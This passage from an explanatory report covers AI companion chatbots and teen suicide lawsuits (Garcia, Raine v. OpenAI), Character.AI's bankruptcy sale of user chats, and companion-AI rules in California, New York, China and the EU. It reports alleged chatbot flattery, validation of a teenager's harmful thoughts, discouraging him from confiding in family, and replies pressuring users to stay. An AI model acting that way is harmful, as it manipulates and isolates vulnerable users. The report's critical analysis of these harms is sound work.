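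The parties agreed to settle before a jury heard the evidence. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* reports that they reached the agreement in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. Related lawsuits in other states were also settled, according to Newsday. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) puts the final dismissal of Garcia's case in October 2026.

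### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in autumn 2024 and was soon confiding in it. Shi and colleagues describe people coming to use AI for emotional support in a similar way, without having planned to.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated whatever Adam said, including his most harmful thoughts. They say it told him it knew him better than his brother did, and discouraged him from opening up to his mother. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. Adam died two weeks before the flattering GPT-4o update, so the case concerns the version in general use before it.

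OpenAI denied in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for anyone under 18 and prohibited bypassing its safeguards. At the time, no court had ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to his death.

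Much of what both sides say could be true of the same conversations. A chatbot could recommend a helpline a hundred times and also tell a boy that nobody else understands him. The referrals might then do little good, because the chatbot would be undermining his reasons for turning to anyone else.

### What a single case can show

A complete log can prove that a chatbot wrote something harmful, and so that its safeguards can fail. It can also show whether the chatbot introduced an idea or repeated one the user already had. A lawsuit may force a company to disclose what it knew about the risk, which outside researchers cannot do.

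It is much harder to establish what would have happened without the chatbot. After Sewell's decline began, a therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know that he used Character.AI and thought social media was the cause. The app may have made him ill, or a developing illness may have drawn him to the app, which then made it worse. His journal and messages are consistent with either explanation.

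A case also can't show how common such harm is. Suppose an app has a million teenage users, and 10 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, which is roughly the American rate for older teenagers. About 100 users would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect. If the app raised the risk by a tenth, about 110 would die, but chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 10 in either direction. If it lowered the risk by a tenth, about 90 would die, and the families of the ten users it saved wouldn't know it had done so. In all three situations, some bereaved families would find distressing conversations on their child's phone.

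A jury would have to decide whether the company was responsible for one death. Legislators need to know how a chatbot's design affects all its users, so they need research trials and population data as well as cases. Researchers can use the cases to help decide what to measure, such as whether a chatbot discourages users from confiding in their families.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

In autumn 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company called this step more conservative than those of its competitors, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked Character.AI and a dozen other companies for stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional replies. Kentucky sued Character.AI the next month. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit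 With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case by a state.

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology, but did not want the app. A banker for the company had approached about 28 potential buyers and received only one proposal, which the company considered unusable, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining notice of interest*.

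The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court two days after the filing that any buyer of the app or its data should meet nine conditions. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, and his explainer describe several of them:

- Check users' ages without relying only on the birthdate they give.
- Remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers.
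- Obtain consent before processing sensitive data.
- Limit the use of conversations for advertising and for training models.
- Let all users delete their data before any sale.

The standard contract that the company drew up for bidders in November included none of the nine conditions, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The company then chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm formed the day before, as its opening bidder. The states objected again. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The proposed terms would have let the buyer resell the chats and ignore requests to delete data, although Character.AI's privacy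 policy had said it did not sell personal information for money. The judge accepted the opening bid on condition that the company name the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction. Character.AI's statement of 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid at "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives only the cash portion, $24.7 million. The difference may be mostly debts that the buyer will take over, since court papers describe the opening bid as $10 million in cash plus liabilities. Disney won its licence for $20 million. Neither sale is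 final, as the court will consider them on 7 and 8 December.

Character.AI says the buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This would meet one of the states' main demands, but only for children whom the company has identified as minors. The states suspect that many other children signed up with an adult's birthdate. Jones adds that deleting children's chats doesn't remove what the company's models may have learned from them. In earlier cases, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made companies destroy models built from improperly obtained data.

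### What users lose when a companion closes

Adult users will keep their characters and chat histories if the court approves the sale. They could have lost both if Disney's licence had been the only deal. Someone with a close bond might see the chat history as part of the companion. Deleting it would keep private confessions from the new owner, but would also erase the record of what the two have said to each other. The states propose letting everyone delete their data before the sale, which would leave this choice to users.

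A companion can also change while the app keeps running. The new owner could replace the model or restrict what characters may discuss, as Replika did with erotic roleplay. A buyer that depends on subscriptions has a reason to avoid upsetting users this way, but also to keep any feature that makes them afraid to leave.

Character.AI has already ended open-ended conversations for users under 18. Researchers could study the effects by comparing users who were just under 18 when the limit began with users who had just turned 18. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so a difference in loneliness or distress over the following months would probably come from losing the characters. If the younger group was upset for a week and then did as well as the older group or better, the companions had probably brought little lasting benefit. Teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another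 app would make the comparison less reliable.

### What the rules require

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published broader draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025.

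| Subject | California, SB 243 | New York | China, December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis response | Procedure to prevent self-harm content and refer users to help | Procedure to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help | A person takes over the chat and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Disclosure that it is an AI | When a reasonable person could be misled | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours of continued use | Required, with extra reminders for signs of over-reliance |
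| Minors | Reminders every three hours to take a break and that it is an AI; limits on sexual content | No separate rules | Special mode for minors; guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Flattery | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Ban on emotional manipulation |
| Dependence | Only the break reminders for minors | Not mentioned | Ban on making dependence a design goal; reminder after two hours; easy exit |

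California's law, SB 243, applies its rules for minors only when the company knows that a user is a minor. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early version of the bill would also have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging heavier use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. New York's attorney general enforces that state's law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

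Most people who seek support from AI use general assistants, so it matters whether the laws' definitions include them. California's law covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, which could include ChatGPT. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and discussing personal matters. A company could argue that its general assistant was not designed for this, even if some users regularly confide in it.

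The FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 into the effects of AI companions on children and teenagers. It ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test for harm, enforce age limits, inform users of risks and make money from engagement. The questions about engagement are relevant to dependence, but the announcement does not mention flattery. The inquiry does not require companies to change their chatbots, although its findings could lead to enforcement or new rules.

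The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty is due to apply from August 2026. It covers only disclosure and applies to chatbots of every kind.

### Do such measures work?

Telling users that they are talking to an AI probably does little to prevent attachment. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew they were talking to an AI, yet those with a friendly version were sadder at parting. A companion may also encourage a user to believe that it is conscious or loves her, and she can believe this while accepting that it is an AI. Some people confide in an AI because it isn't a person who might judge them.

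Reminders every three hours will rarely appear. In the device records that Maheux and colleagues analysed, even the heaviest young user averaged slightly less than three hours a day on AI apps, and probably not in one sitting. Garcia cites reports that people spend more than two hours a day on Character.AI, but many of them would still never see a reminder. China's two-hour reminder would reach more people, but they might not stop when they see it.

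Warnings about flattery did little to reduce its influence in the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues. Rules limiting the flattery itself might do more, but regulators would need an agreed way to measure it, and existing tests give different results about which models flatter most.

The case for crisis procedures is stronger. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, chatbots often failed to discourage self-harm or point to outside help when users expressed suicidal thoughts, and this seems clearly worth improving. But none of the trials of AI companions measured whether a referral led anyone to seek help, and California's annual reports will count referrals but not what happened afterward. By OpenAI's account, Adam Raine's conversations alone would have added more than 100 referrals to that count.

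China has proposed a rule that users must be able to leave easily. It targets the kind of pressure that De Freitas and colleagues measured when users say goodbye. A regulator could repeat their test by saying goodbye to each app a few hundred times and counting the replies that pressure the user to stay. Fewer such replies would make leaving easier, but no one has yet tested whether they would also make users less dependent.
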